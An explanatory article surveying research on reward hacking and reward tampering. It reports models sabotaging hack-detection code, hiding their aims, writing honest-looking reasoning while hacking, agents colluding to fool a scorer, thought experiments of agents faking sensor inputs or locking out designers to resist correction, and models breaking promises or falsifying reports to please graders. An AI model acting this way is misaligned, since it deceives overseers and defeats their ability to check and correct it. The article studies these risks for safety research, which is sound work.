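The model learned to hack, as expected, and its misalignment rose on all the evaluations at about the same time. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims behind a friendly reply. Nobody had trained it to do either. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

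One explanation is that an update can make a hack more likely in several ways. It could strengthen a narrow rule, such as exiting early in coding tests, or a broader tendency, such as a readiness to break rules when doing so helps, which would also affect the model's behavior on other tasks. Pretraining text is full of people who cheat and also lie, so the broader tendency may already exist in the model and be easy for training to strengthen.

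Outsiders couldn't check this result directly because Anthropic's model weights and training environments are private. Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with public models, using two sizes of Olmo 3, whose whole training process is open, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They generated about 70,000 documents describing the hacks and trained the models on competitive programming problems. Their control models went through the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled.

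They reproduced the hacking more reliably than the misalignment. With descriptions in the prompt, all four models learned to hack in most runs, even though the prompt asked them not to. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models failed to. The researchers also combined documents and prompt by accident, through a configuration error, and got some of their most extreme examples of misalignment that way. These were some of the more misaligned runs, along with one GPT-OSS run for comparison:

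| Source of knowledge | Model | Average of six evaluations | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 12.8% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B | 6.3% | 25% |
| Both | Olmo 7B | 14.8% | 71% |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B | 2.3% | 0% |

A single evaluation accounts for most of these averages. In the second row, the 65% rate for framing a colleague contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points (65/6). "Broadly misaligned" suggests more than a model that frames colleagues but otherwise behaves almost normally. The controls weaken the result further, because the control version of Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which makes that model's increase less clearly significant than its high average suggests. In the combined setting, GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned than its baseline.

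MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training on documents about hacking did not by itself raise misalignment. In the replication, it did raise misalignment in the larger model of each family, before any reinforcement learning. Some of those models' later misalignment may therefore come from the documents rather than from hacking during reinforcement learning.

The replication therefore supports the weaker claim that learning to hack can lead to other misconduct, but it does not establish how often this happens. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the difference in results might be due to their training environments or to their models, which are much smaller than Anthropic's. The original effect may also depend on details of Anthropic's training that outsiders cannot examine.

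Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo 32B with a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under a fairly strong penalty, the model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning described solving the problem honestly. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about the hack. The penalty may have preserved how the model wrote while its actions changed. Anyone checking the model's reasoning for hacking would have missed it. The runs with the penalty also showed less misalignment elsewhere, and Golechha and colleagues think the model may have memorized the hack, leaving less to generalize.

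*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) also found partial transfer. It trained language models on four "vulnerability games", each with a different loophole. In one, a model could earn reward by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests. In the others, it could copy text to raise an automatic quality score, overstate how many of its answers were right, or change a score field it had access to. Models often found the loophole without being told to look for it, and this behavior carried over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". In some cases, ordinary performance held steady or improved while the hidden exploit became more common, so a developer who watched only the usual scores would have thought the training had succeeded.

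### Telling the model that it may hack

If a hack does harm partly because of how the model interprets it, developers might limit the harm by changing that interpretation. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that hacking is acceptable. One version asked the model to hack whenever it could, because this would help the researchers understand their environments. A single line of this kind reduced final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases.

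The hack and its reward are the same whether the prompt forbids hacking or invites it. But when the prompt forbids hacking, a model that hacks is also disobeying, and the update reinforces both behaviors. When the prompt invites hacking, a model that exits before the tests run is following instructions, so the update is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to break rules.

A second explanation is that training changes the model less when the prompt invites hacking. Suppose the model hacks in 1% of attempts under a normal prompt and in 80% under an inviting one. Reaching 99% under the normal prompt requires a large change, and some of that change may affect how the model behaves elsewhere. Under the inviting prompt, the model already hacks most of the time, and what it does learn may stay tied to the line that invites the hack. The two explanations are compatible, and the reduction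 in misalignment alone doesn't show which matters more.

The method implies that a warning against cheating can reduce cheating in a trained model but could backfire in a training prompt. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests of already trained models, the strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although eight models still passed tests by cheating and the prompt increased cheating in four. If the grader keeps rewarding hacks it fails to detect during training, the model learns that it can ignore the warning.

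Inoculation doesn't stop the hacking itself. The trained model has still practised exiting early thousands of times and may have learned little about fixing bugs. It also still hacks when a prompt encourages it to, and ordinary users may do so by accident, for example by writing "just make the tests pass" when they probably want working code. Golechha and colleagues found that training on documents about hacks mostly didn't make their models hack more before reinforcement learning, except when the prompt mildly encouraged it, which suggests that slight encouragement can be enough.

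A reduction of 75–90% also leaves some misalignment, which could matter a lot in a model that millions of people use. Developers have to suspect that an environment is hackable before they can write a suitable line for it. Adding the line everywhere would invite hacks in environments where the model might otherwise have worked honestly. Fixing a loophole is better when developers can find it, because the model then never gets reward for a hack that it could generalize from.

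### How cheating spreads between models

A model can also learn a hack from another model. Developers often train a smaller student model to imitate the answers of a more capable teacher. In the vulnerability games, students acquired their teachers' exploits this way, although nobody had rewarded the students for them. A developer who uses another company's model as a teacher may therefore inherit the effects of a faulty grader that the developer has never seen. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned by imitation.

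Agents can also copy each other's cheats without any change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. A submission counted as a cheat if it passed an automated check without properly doing the task.

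When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop agents from using it. When Vaid changed only the cheat's label, from accepted to rejected, most agents still copied it. In another experiment, 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents could still see from the shared record that a cheat was possible and how to do it. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore prevent copying better than labeling them as rejected.

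The effect also carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record, which gave them no cheat to copy. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record, so the earlier example accounts for 38 percentage points. The agents seem to have learned something more general than a particular trick, perhaps the impression that cheating is normal on this team.

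In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a cheater had a 44% chance of passing the habit to each neighbour, one with two honest neighbours would produce 0.88 new cheaters on average, and cheating would tend to die out. One with three honest neighbours would produce 1.32, and cheating would tend to grow until it ran out of honest agents nearby. The real chance per neighbour could be lower, because some agents had more than one cheating neighbour. Still, the spread of cheating may depend as much on how many neighbours each agent can see as on how often an agent cheats alone. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time can't measure that spread. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, roughly 1,200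 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages and used it to work together on fooling a scorer.

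## When an agent gains by changing its own reward signal

A coding agent can get full reward by editing a configuration file so that every test counts as passed, even if the tests match the true reward exactly. The reward signal comes from a physical system, which includes a program in a computer's memory, the files or sensors it reads, and the wires that carry the result. The standard setup assumes that the agent can't change these parts at will, but an agent in the real world may be able to.

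Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an agent gains by changing its own reward signal. They thought that agents at the time mostly could not tamper seriously with their rewards. Coding agents that edit test configurations now have some of that ability.

### Paths from an action to a reward

Everitt and colleagues draw each situation as a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the arrow's source when it acts.

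In the diagram of an ordinary task, solid arrows run from each action to the next state, from each state to the one after it, and from each state to its reward. The first action can therefore affect the next reward only by changing the state:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$$

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. So in a causal diagram, anything the agent could benefit from influencing must lie on a path of arrows from an action to a reward.

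To allow for tampering, Everitt and colleagues add a circle $\Theta^R_t$ for the reward function in force at each step, so that the reward is $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$. If the agent's actions can change the function, there is a second path:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$$

An agent can get reward by bringing about a state that the reward function rewards, or by changing which states the function rewards. People usually care about the state the agent brings about, not the contents of the reward function, so they want the agent to use only the first method.

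The function also needs information about the state. Two more circles represent this: the observation $O_t$, and $\Theta^O_t$, which determines how the observation depends on the state. An agent that can alter a sensor has a third path:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

These diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow marks only a possible influence. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by rewriting it, even though the diagram still contains the path.

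### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds. In the first version, one number sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock. The agent can flip either between −1 and +1 by standing on a particular square. The numbers start out wrong, rewarding rocks, but the user corrects them if the agent passes by. An agent that maximizes its reward sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the true reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

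Avoiding the user would also be tampering. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by breaking a condition the designers rely on. Here, they rely on the agent to leave the numbers alone and not to walk around the person who would correct them. Whether an agent has tampered therefore depends on what the designers assumed. It can't be determined from the states, actions and rewards alone, because a Markov decision process doesn't mark which squares are part of the reward function and which are ordinary floor.

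In the second version, the agent can't change the numbers, but it can add fake diamonds to its camera's view, like small pictures taped to the lens. It sees four squares at a time. Its best plan is to cover all four with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area, where the reward function, working exactly as written, counts the fakes as diamonds.

Coding agents' hacks include both changing the reward function and tampering with its inputs. Editing the configuration file changes the function. Exiting early with a success code is closer to tampering with the inputs, because that code normally indicates that the tests ran and passed, and with the hack it no longer does. The lookup table from the leap-year task changes neither the function nor its inputs.

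An agent's incentive to tamper with the inputs to its reward depends partly on whether it also needs those inputs to act. If the grid agent steers by the same camera that determines its reward, taping pictures over the lens makes it harder to find its way. If the reward has its own camera, the incentive is stronger because the agent can fool that camera and still see where it is going.

### The delusion box

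Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the extreme case, in which an agent has complete control over its own inputs. Every observation from the environment passes through a device they call a delusion box, which the agent can program to change the observation in any way.

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation. It can therefore program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum, and leave everything else as it was. Ring and Orseau show that it will do this, at the latest, once its probability that the box exists satisfies

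$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without using the box. If honest work brings 0.5, a probability above 2/3 is enough, and if honest work brings 0.9, about 91% is enough. The calculation favours honest work, since it assumes that an agent would get perfect reward by ignoring the box if there turned out not to be one. A real agent might switch sooner.

Giving the agent a different goal often doesn't help. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations can have the box fake them, and an agent whose goal is to predict its observations can have the box send something predictable. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from a signal it programmed itself. These arguments concern idealized agents that have unlimited computing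 power and already have good evidence that the box exists.

### A box that displays how good the world is

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses a different thought experiment to examine how an agent would discover that its reward can be separated from what the reward is supposed to measure. It starts by assuming that there are no specification problems. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

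The agent has to learn from experience what its reward depends on. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, so the agent can raise it only by improving the world. The proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera records. These numbers are the same as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so ordinary experience can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

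The agent can distinguish between the hypotheses by making the numbers differ. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an account of the argument by the people who made it, suggests that the agent could hold a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis.

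The experiment can have only one result, because the agent always receives the number that came through the camera. The belief the designers hoped for lasts only until the agent tests it. After that, an agent that maximizes reward gains more from controlling what the camera records than from improving the world.

The designers might try to prevent this by holding up pieces of paper themselves during training and pressing a button to indicate that these rewards don't count. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen points out that a slightly longer hypothesis would still fit, namely that the reward is what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. He thinks adding enough complications of this sort might keep the agent from ever considering the proximal hypothesis, and would like people to investigate.

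Cohen also dislikes the term "specification gaming", because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. In his example the specification is perfect, but a physical system still has to deliver the reward.

### Which assumptions matter most

*Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of arguments about how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists seven assumptions that the paper makes, numbered 0 to 6. The first five lead to the experiment with the sheet of paper. Most examples of where these assumptions can fail come from Cohen's interview.

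| | Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent plans over the long term, in an unknown environment, to achieve a goal | A model trained only to imitate people |
| 1 | It identifies possible goals at least as well as a person | A narrow agent that never has to work out what its task is |
| 2 | It seeks knowledge rationally when it is uncertain | An agent that Cohen designed to violate this assumption |
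| 3 | It has no large built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis | A chess program |
| 4 | Testing the hypotheses costs little | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards |

Assumption 5 is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out. Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest it is possible to win. Both concern what happens when people try to stop the agent. The agent can have a reason to test even without these assumptions.

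A small calculation shows why assumption 3 and the agent's time horizon matter. Suppose honest work brings a reward of 0.6 per step, the paper would bring 1 if the proximal hypothesis is right, and the agent forgoes 0.6 of reward from work to run the test. An agent that gives the proximal hypothesis a 1% chance expects to gain 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 on each later step, so the test is worthwhile if its horizon includes more than 150 later steps. If it gives the hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance, the horizon must include more than 1.5 billion. With a horizon of only five later steps, the test is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the proximal hypothesis is more than 30% likely.

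Cohen expects even a very capable chess program to violate assumption 3, because the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is much simpler than one involving a planet with a computer that simulates the game. But an agent that works with cameras and computers has to understand them anyway, so the hypothesis that its reward depends on one of them adds little complexity. Coding agents seem closer to this case, since they work on programs like the one that scores them.

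The argument also fits language models less well because Cohen's agent observes its reward as it acts. A language model may never see its score, in which case it can't hold up the paper and check whether its reward changes. Training can still reinforce tampering that happens by chance, even if the model had no hypothesis about where the score came from.

*Threat Model Literature Review* says the paper states its assumptions clearly but argues for each only briefly. The review finds assumption 0 far from obvious, and says the paper doesn't make clear which assumptions hold for systems built with current methods. It also objects that the agent might have learned some goal other than reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that agents trained with common methods generally pursue reward.

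In the interview, Cohen replies that certainty about one hypothesis would handicap an agent. For example, an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games needs to work out what brings a high score in each one. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to consider many hypotheses about coins and enemies, but a weaker reason to expect them to consider the wire that carries the score, since an agent can win most games without thinking about the wire.

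### Judging the future by the current reward function

One proposed remedy changes how the agent evaluates its plans. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested it in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. A standard agent at step $k$ tries to maximize the rewards it will actually receive, and each of these depends on the reward function in force at the time:

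$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$$

Schmidhuber's agent instead predicts the future states and scores all of them with the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k)$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta^R$. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function.

Suppose the can-collecting robot has two steps left and its reward function gives a reward of 1 for each can. In the first step it can collect a can or rewrite the function so that every state from the next one onward gives a reward of 10. In the second step it can collect a can or do nothing.

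| Plan | Cans | Standard agent's total | Current-RF agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect, then collect | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Rewrite, then collect | 1 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Rewrite, then do nothing | 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The standard agent rewrites its reward function and then has no reason to collect anything. The current-RF agent can also predict that rewriting would bring it a reward of 10 at each step. But it evaluates that future with its current reward function, which rewards collecting cans, and rewriting uses a step in which it could have collected one.

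This works because the robot can run its reward function on imagined futures. The magic box in Cohen's example can't be used this way, because it shows only how good the world is now. The agent would first have to learn a reward function from the numbers it has seen, which fit both hypotheses. Current-RF optimization therefore helps most when the reward function is a program the agent can run, and it doesn't solve the problem of learning what the reward depends on.

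### Resistance to correction

An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function may have a reason to protect that function, even if the function is wrong. Suppose the designers meant to reward cans but wrote a function that gives a reward of 1 for coffee cups and 0 for cans. The robot has three steps, and a designer will come in and fix the function after the first step unless the robot spends that step locking the door.

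If the robot doesn't lock the door, it gets one cup and then, with the corrected function, collects two cans. By its current function, this is worth 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. If it locks the door, it loses a step but can then take two cups, for 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so it locks the door. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent of this kind likewise avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their reward functions for this reason.

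This argument depends on the robot taking into account that its later actions will follow a different function. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores this and plans as if its current function will determine everything it does.

| First step | What happens next | Agent that considers the change | Agent that ignores the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a cup | The designer corrects the function and the robot collects two cans | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
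| Lock the door | The robot takes two cups | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

The agent that ignores the change wrongly expects to take three cups, so it has no reason to lock the door, and the designer comes in and corrects it. In the grid, an agent like this passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

Because its prediction is false, the agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. It also makes no effort to protect its reward function from accidents. It would be willing to damage the function on its way to a cup, because having no incentive to change the function doesn't make it take care not to. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether designers care more about protecting the function from accidents or about being able to correct it.

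Their guarantees also depend on three conditions that might not hold. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other agents can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the function must give no information about what will happen in the world. If it does give such information, an agent that considers changes might alter the function to see how the user reacts. Third, the function must reward states of the world, not the contents of future reward functions.

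A third design lets the agent plan for corrections but not influence them. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then maximizes that function. It gains nothing by locking the designer out, because the designer would have come in under the harmless policy. But the agent might ignore a real correction that the designer would not have made under that policy, and the predictions can take a lot of computation. The agent might also interrogate people or use other unacceptable means to find out what they want.

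### Fake diamonds and the agent's beliefs

Keeping the reward function fixed doesn't protect its inputs. If the function counts diamonds in the camera image, a current-RF agent, which judges plans by its current reward function, can still plan to tape pictures of diamonds to the lens because those images score highly.

In principle, a reward function that takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations as input could stop rewarding the agent once it had used the tape. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. The function rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. But designers who knew the policy could program it directly, and wouldn't need reinforcement learning.

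In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, so that its observations affect the reward only through those beliefs. An agent that has just taped four fake diamonds to its lens presumably still believes there is one real diamond, so its reward doesn't change.

This works only if the agent's beliefs are accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with inaccurate beliefs would have much simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of large errors, but an agent can be competent at nearly everything and still be wrong about the thing its reward depends on.

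The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function that bases reward on the first number would now reward the agent for keeping diamonds out. An agent that foresees this may resist retraining, just as the robot locked the door. Designers can again have the agent ignore such changes when it plans, but then they have to update the reward function each time the representation changes. This is hard in a neural network because the numbers that represent a belief aren't labeled.

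### Whether training produces such an agent

Everitt and colleagues describe agents that explicitly predict the results of each plan and score them. A trained neural network may not work like that. Ordinary training also doesn't push a network towards judging the future by its current reward function, since training also reinforces attempts that pass only because the network rewrote the tests.

The training method can affect whether an agent resists being overridden. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study what happens when a person or the environment sometimes replaces the agent's chosen action, and find that some standard agents ignore this possibility. One explanation is that training methods estimate an action's value differently. Q-learning assumes that the best available action will follow, while SARSA uses the action that actually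 follows. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may therefore naturally produce agents that ignore future changes, while some variants of SARSA may produce agents that take them into account. But both methods learn from the rewards they receive, so an agent trained with either can still gain by tampering with those rewards.

Developers can get part of the benefit without changing how the agent plans. They can keep a copy of the original tests on another computer and use it to score the agent's finished code. Rewriting the local test file then earns the agent nothing, because the original tests still determine the score. This protects only the reward function, so code that exits early with the success signal could still fool the original tests. An agent that could reach the other computer could also change the copy. Everitt and colleagues expect isolation and encryption to become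 less reliable as agents grow more capable, so they would prefer agents that have nothing to gain from bypassing them.

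## Whether training on reward makes an agent want reward

An agent gains from rewriting its tests to get a higher reward only if it cares about the reward. The agents in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams do care, because they choose between plans based on how much reward each would bring. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning mostly won't produce such agents.

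### What the reward does during training

Turner's argument starts from the role of reward in the training algorithm. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the algorithm changes the network's weights $\theta$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $R$ is the return, $b$ is a baseline such as the group's average return, and $\eta$ scales the step. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The return affects only how far the weights move along this direction and whether they move the opposite way, which they do if $R$ is below $b$. The formula doesn't require the network to represent reward or aim for it. The network comes to aim for reward only if the updates happen to strengthen a computation that does so.

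*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of what an agent might learn instead of a desire for reward. A robot that gets reward for clearing up trash could end up with a rule like "if the trash detector fires near the centre of view, grab". Reward would have strengthened this rule, but the rule refers only to trash and a movement, not to reward.

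Turner also considers a robot that knows pressing a button would give it unlimited reward. If the robot has never pressed the button, training has never reinforced pressing it. The robot can predict that pressing it would change its weights until it cared about the button and stopped clearing up trash. That outcome is bad by its current goals, so it doesn't press the button, much as someone might refuse an addictive drug. It behaves like Schmidhuber's agent, which judges the future by its current reward function, although nobody designed the robot to do this.

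This works only if the robot acquires an aim worth protecting before it finds the button. If it presses the button by accident on its first day, it gets a large update towards pressing it again. Coding agents are often in a similar position, since they can happen on a way to pass the tests without solving the task early in training and then practise it thousands of times.

### A coin that was always on the right

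In the best-known example of an agent learning a goal other than reward, researchers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin, which they always placed at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. During training, getting reward, collecting the coin and running right had all required the same behaviour, so the rewards could not favour one of these goals over the others. The agent learned the one that was probably easiest for its network to learn.

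Højmark and colleagues mention a similar case outside reinforcement learning, a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. Both systems gave the right outputs in training for a reason their designers hadn't intended.

So training on reward doesn't have to produce an agent that wants reward. But the coin agent could hardly have wanted it, because it was a small network that saw only the game and had no way to learn what a reward function is. A language model can learn this from text about unit tests, reinforcement learning and how examiners behave before it receives its first reward.

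An agent that doesn't want reward may still want something its designers would hate. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post by Meinke, imagines two ways an agent could go wrong when its reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. One version wants reward and takes over its own reward signal. The other ignores the signal but cares about the three measurements, and forces the user to exercise endlessly.

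### Why reward-seeking might win anyway

If the designers of the coin game had put the coin in a different place in each level, running right would have failed most of the time, and training would have weakened that habit. An agent that understood what the game rewarded would still have scored well. Varied training removes narrow goals because they fail in some tasks, but an agent can do well in all of them by working out what each grader rewards and doing it.

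Training also has no obvious way to penalize an agent for seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader behaves just like a model that wants to do the task, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. When the grader rewards the wrong thing, the reward-seeker scores higher than that model.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a framework that both sides of this argument can use. It treats an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the system does. A pattern's chance of ending up in control depends on how strongly its behaviour causes training to select it, and on its implicit prior, meaning how likely it was to arise in the first place. Turner's trash rule has a high prior because it is simple and close to the task. Reward-seeking may have a low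 prior, but training selects for it strongly. Which pattern ends up in control depends on the particular network and its training, and has to be determined empirically.

There is now direct evidence that some language models represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which simple classifiers could detect from the model's internal activity whether an environment was easy to hack. This distinction became sharper over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So part of Fable 5's reward depended on a representation of the grader, which Turner argues a network can do without. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

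These results do not show how much of the models' behaviour the grader explains. A model could also know that a grader exists without putting the grader's preferences first. It might use that knowledge only to work out what an ambiguous task requires.

### Seeking without hacking, and the reverse

People often take reward hacking as proof that a model wants reward. Meinke separates the two by giving an example of each combination:

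| | Hacks the reward | Does not hack |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks reward** | Sees that it could hard-code the test answers, concludes that this would score higher, and does it | Sees the same opportunity, expects a grader to catch it, and refrains |
| **Does not seek reward** | The CoastRunners boat, which has no concept of reward | Solves a coding task as intended without thinking about what scores well |

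The two models in the right-hand column behave alike while a competent grader is watching, but differently when they expect no grader or one they can fool. Meinke thinks current models are already "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, and gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example. Training presumably never rewarded any agent for attacking that company, so the attack can't have been a habit learned from earlier rewards. Meinke concludes that the agents came up with it as a way to get high scores.

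That is a reasonable reading, but a single incident can't rule out other explanations. Training could also have reinforced a general persistence in getting past obstacles, which would lead to break-ins even if the model never considered its score. Telling these explanations apart requires changing only what a model believes about its grader.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI built their experiment around this comparison. They chose not to rely on what models write while reasoning, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, and its written reasoning often fails to match what it then does. In their tests, two checkpoints (versions saved during training) from the development of OpenAI's o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%.

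Telling the model in its prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work reliably either, though it sometimes gives a clear result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a case where a user asked a checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But other models treated such hints as a trap. One decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward this, which makes a reward-seeking model look like one that doesn't seek reward.

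The researchers therefore put the belief into the model's weights by training it on invented documents that took the belief for granted, much as MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught their model about hacks. In one document, a presenter explains that graders see a particular coding style as a sign of expertise. The documents describe only what graders and other people prefer and never show an AI model acting on those preferences, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

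The researchers first taught each model about one party's preferences at a time, and this failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that follows its grader's taste may do so because it assumes users share that taste.

To remove this ambiguity, they set two parties against each other. Let $f$ be a feature of code, such as building a list with a compact one-line expression called a comprehension, and $\neg f$ the alternative, a loop several lines long. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and that another party $D$ prefers $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use $f$:

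$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

With invented numbers, three kinds of model would give these results when $D$ is the users:

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader likes them and users like loops | Comprehensions when it is the other way round | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
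| Likes comprehensions anyway | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Besides comprehensions, the features were two ways of handling errors and the choice between single and double quotation marks. None of these has a right answer, so a model has no reason of its own to resist either option. Each copy was trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each of its two parties.

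Højmark and colleagues use log-odds instead of percentages for most comparisons, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 95% to 96.6%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5.

### How the gap changed as o3 trained

The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, whether the grader was set against users, leadership or the law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap stayed small and changed less.

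A model that had turned against its developers could also show a positive grader gap, but it would side with users against the leadership as well, so the gap in the second comparison should have grown too. That comparison also makes it unlikely that late checkpoints had just become better at using what they had read in the documents. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

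| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap rises from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

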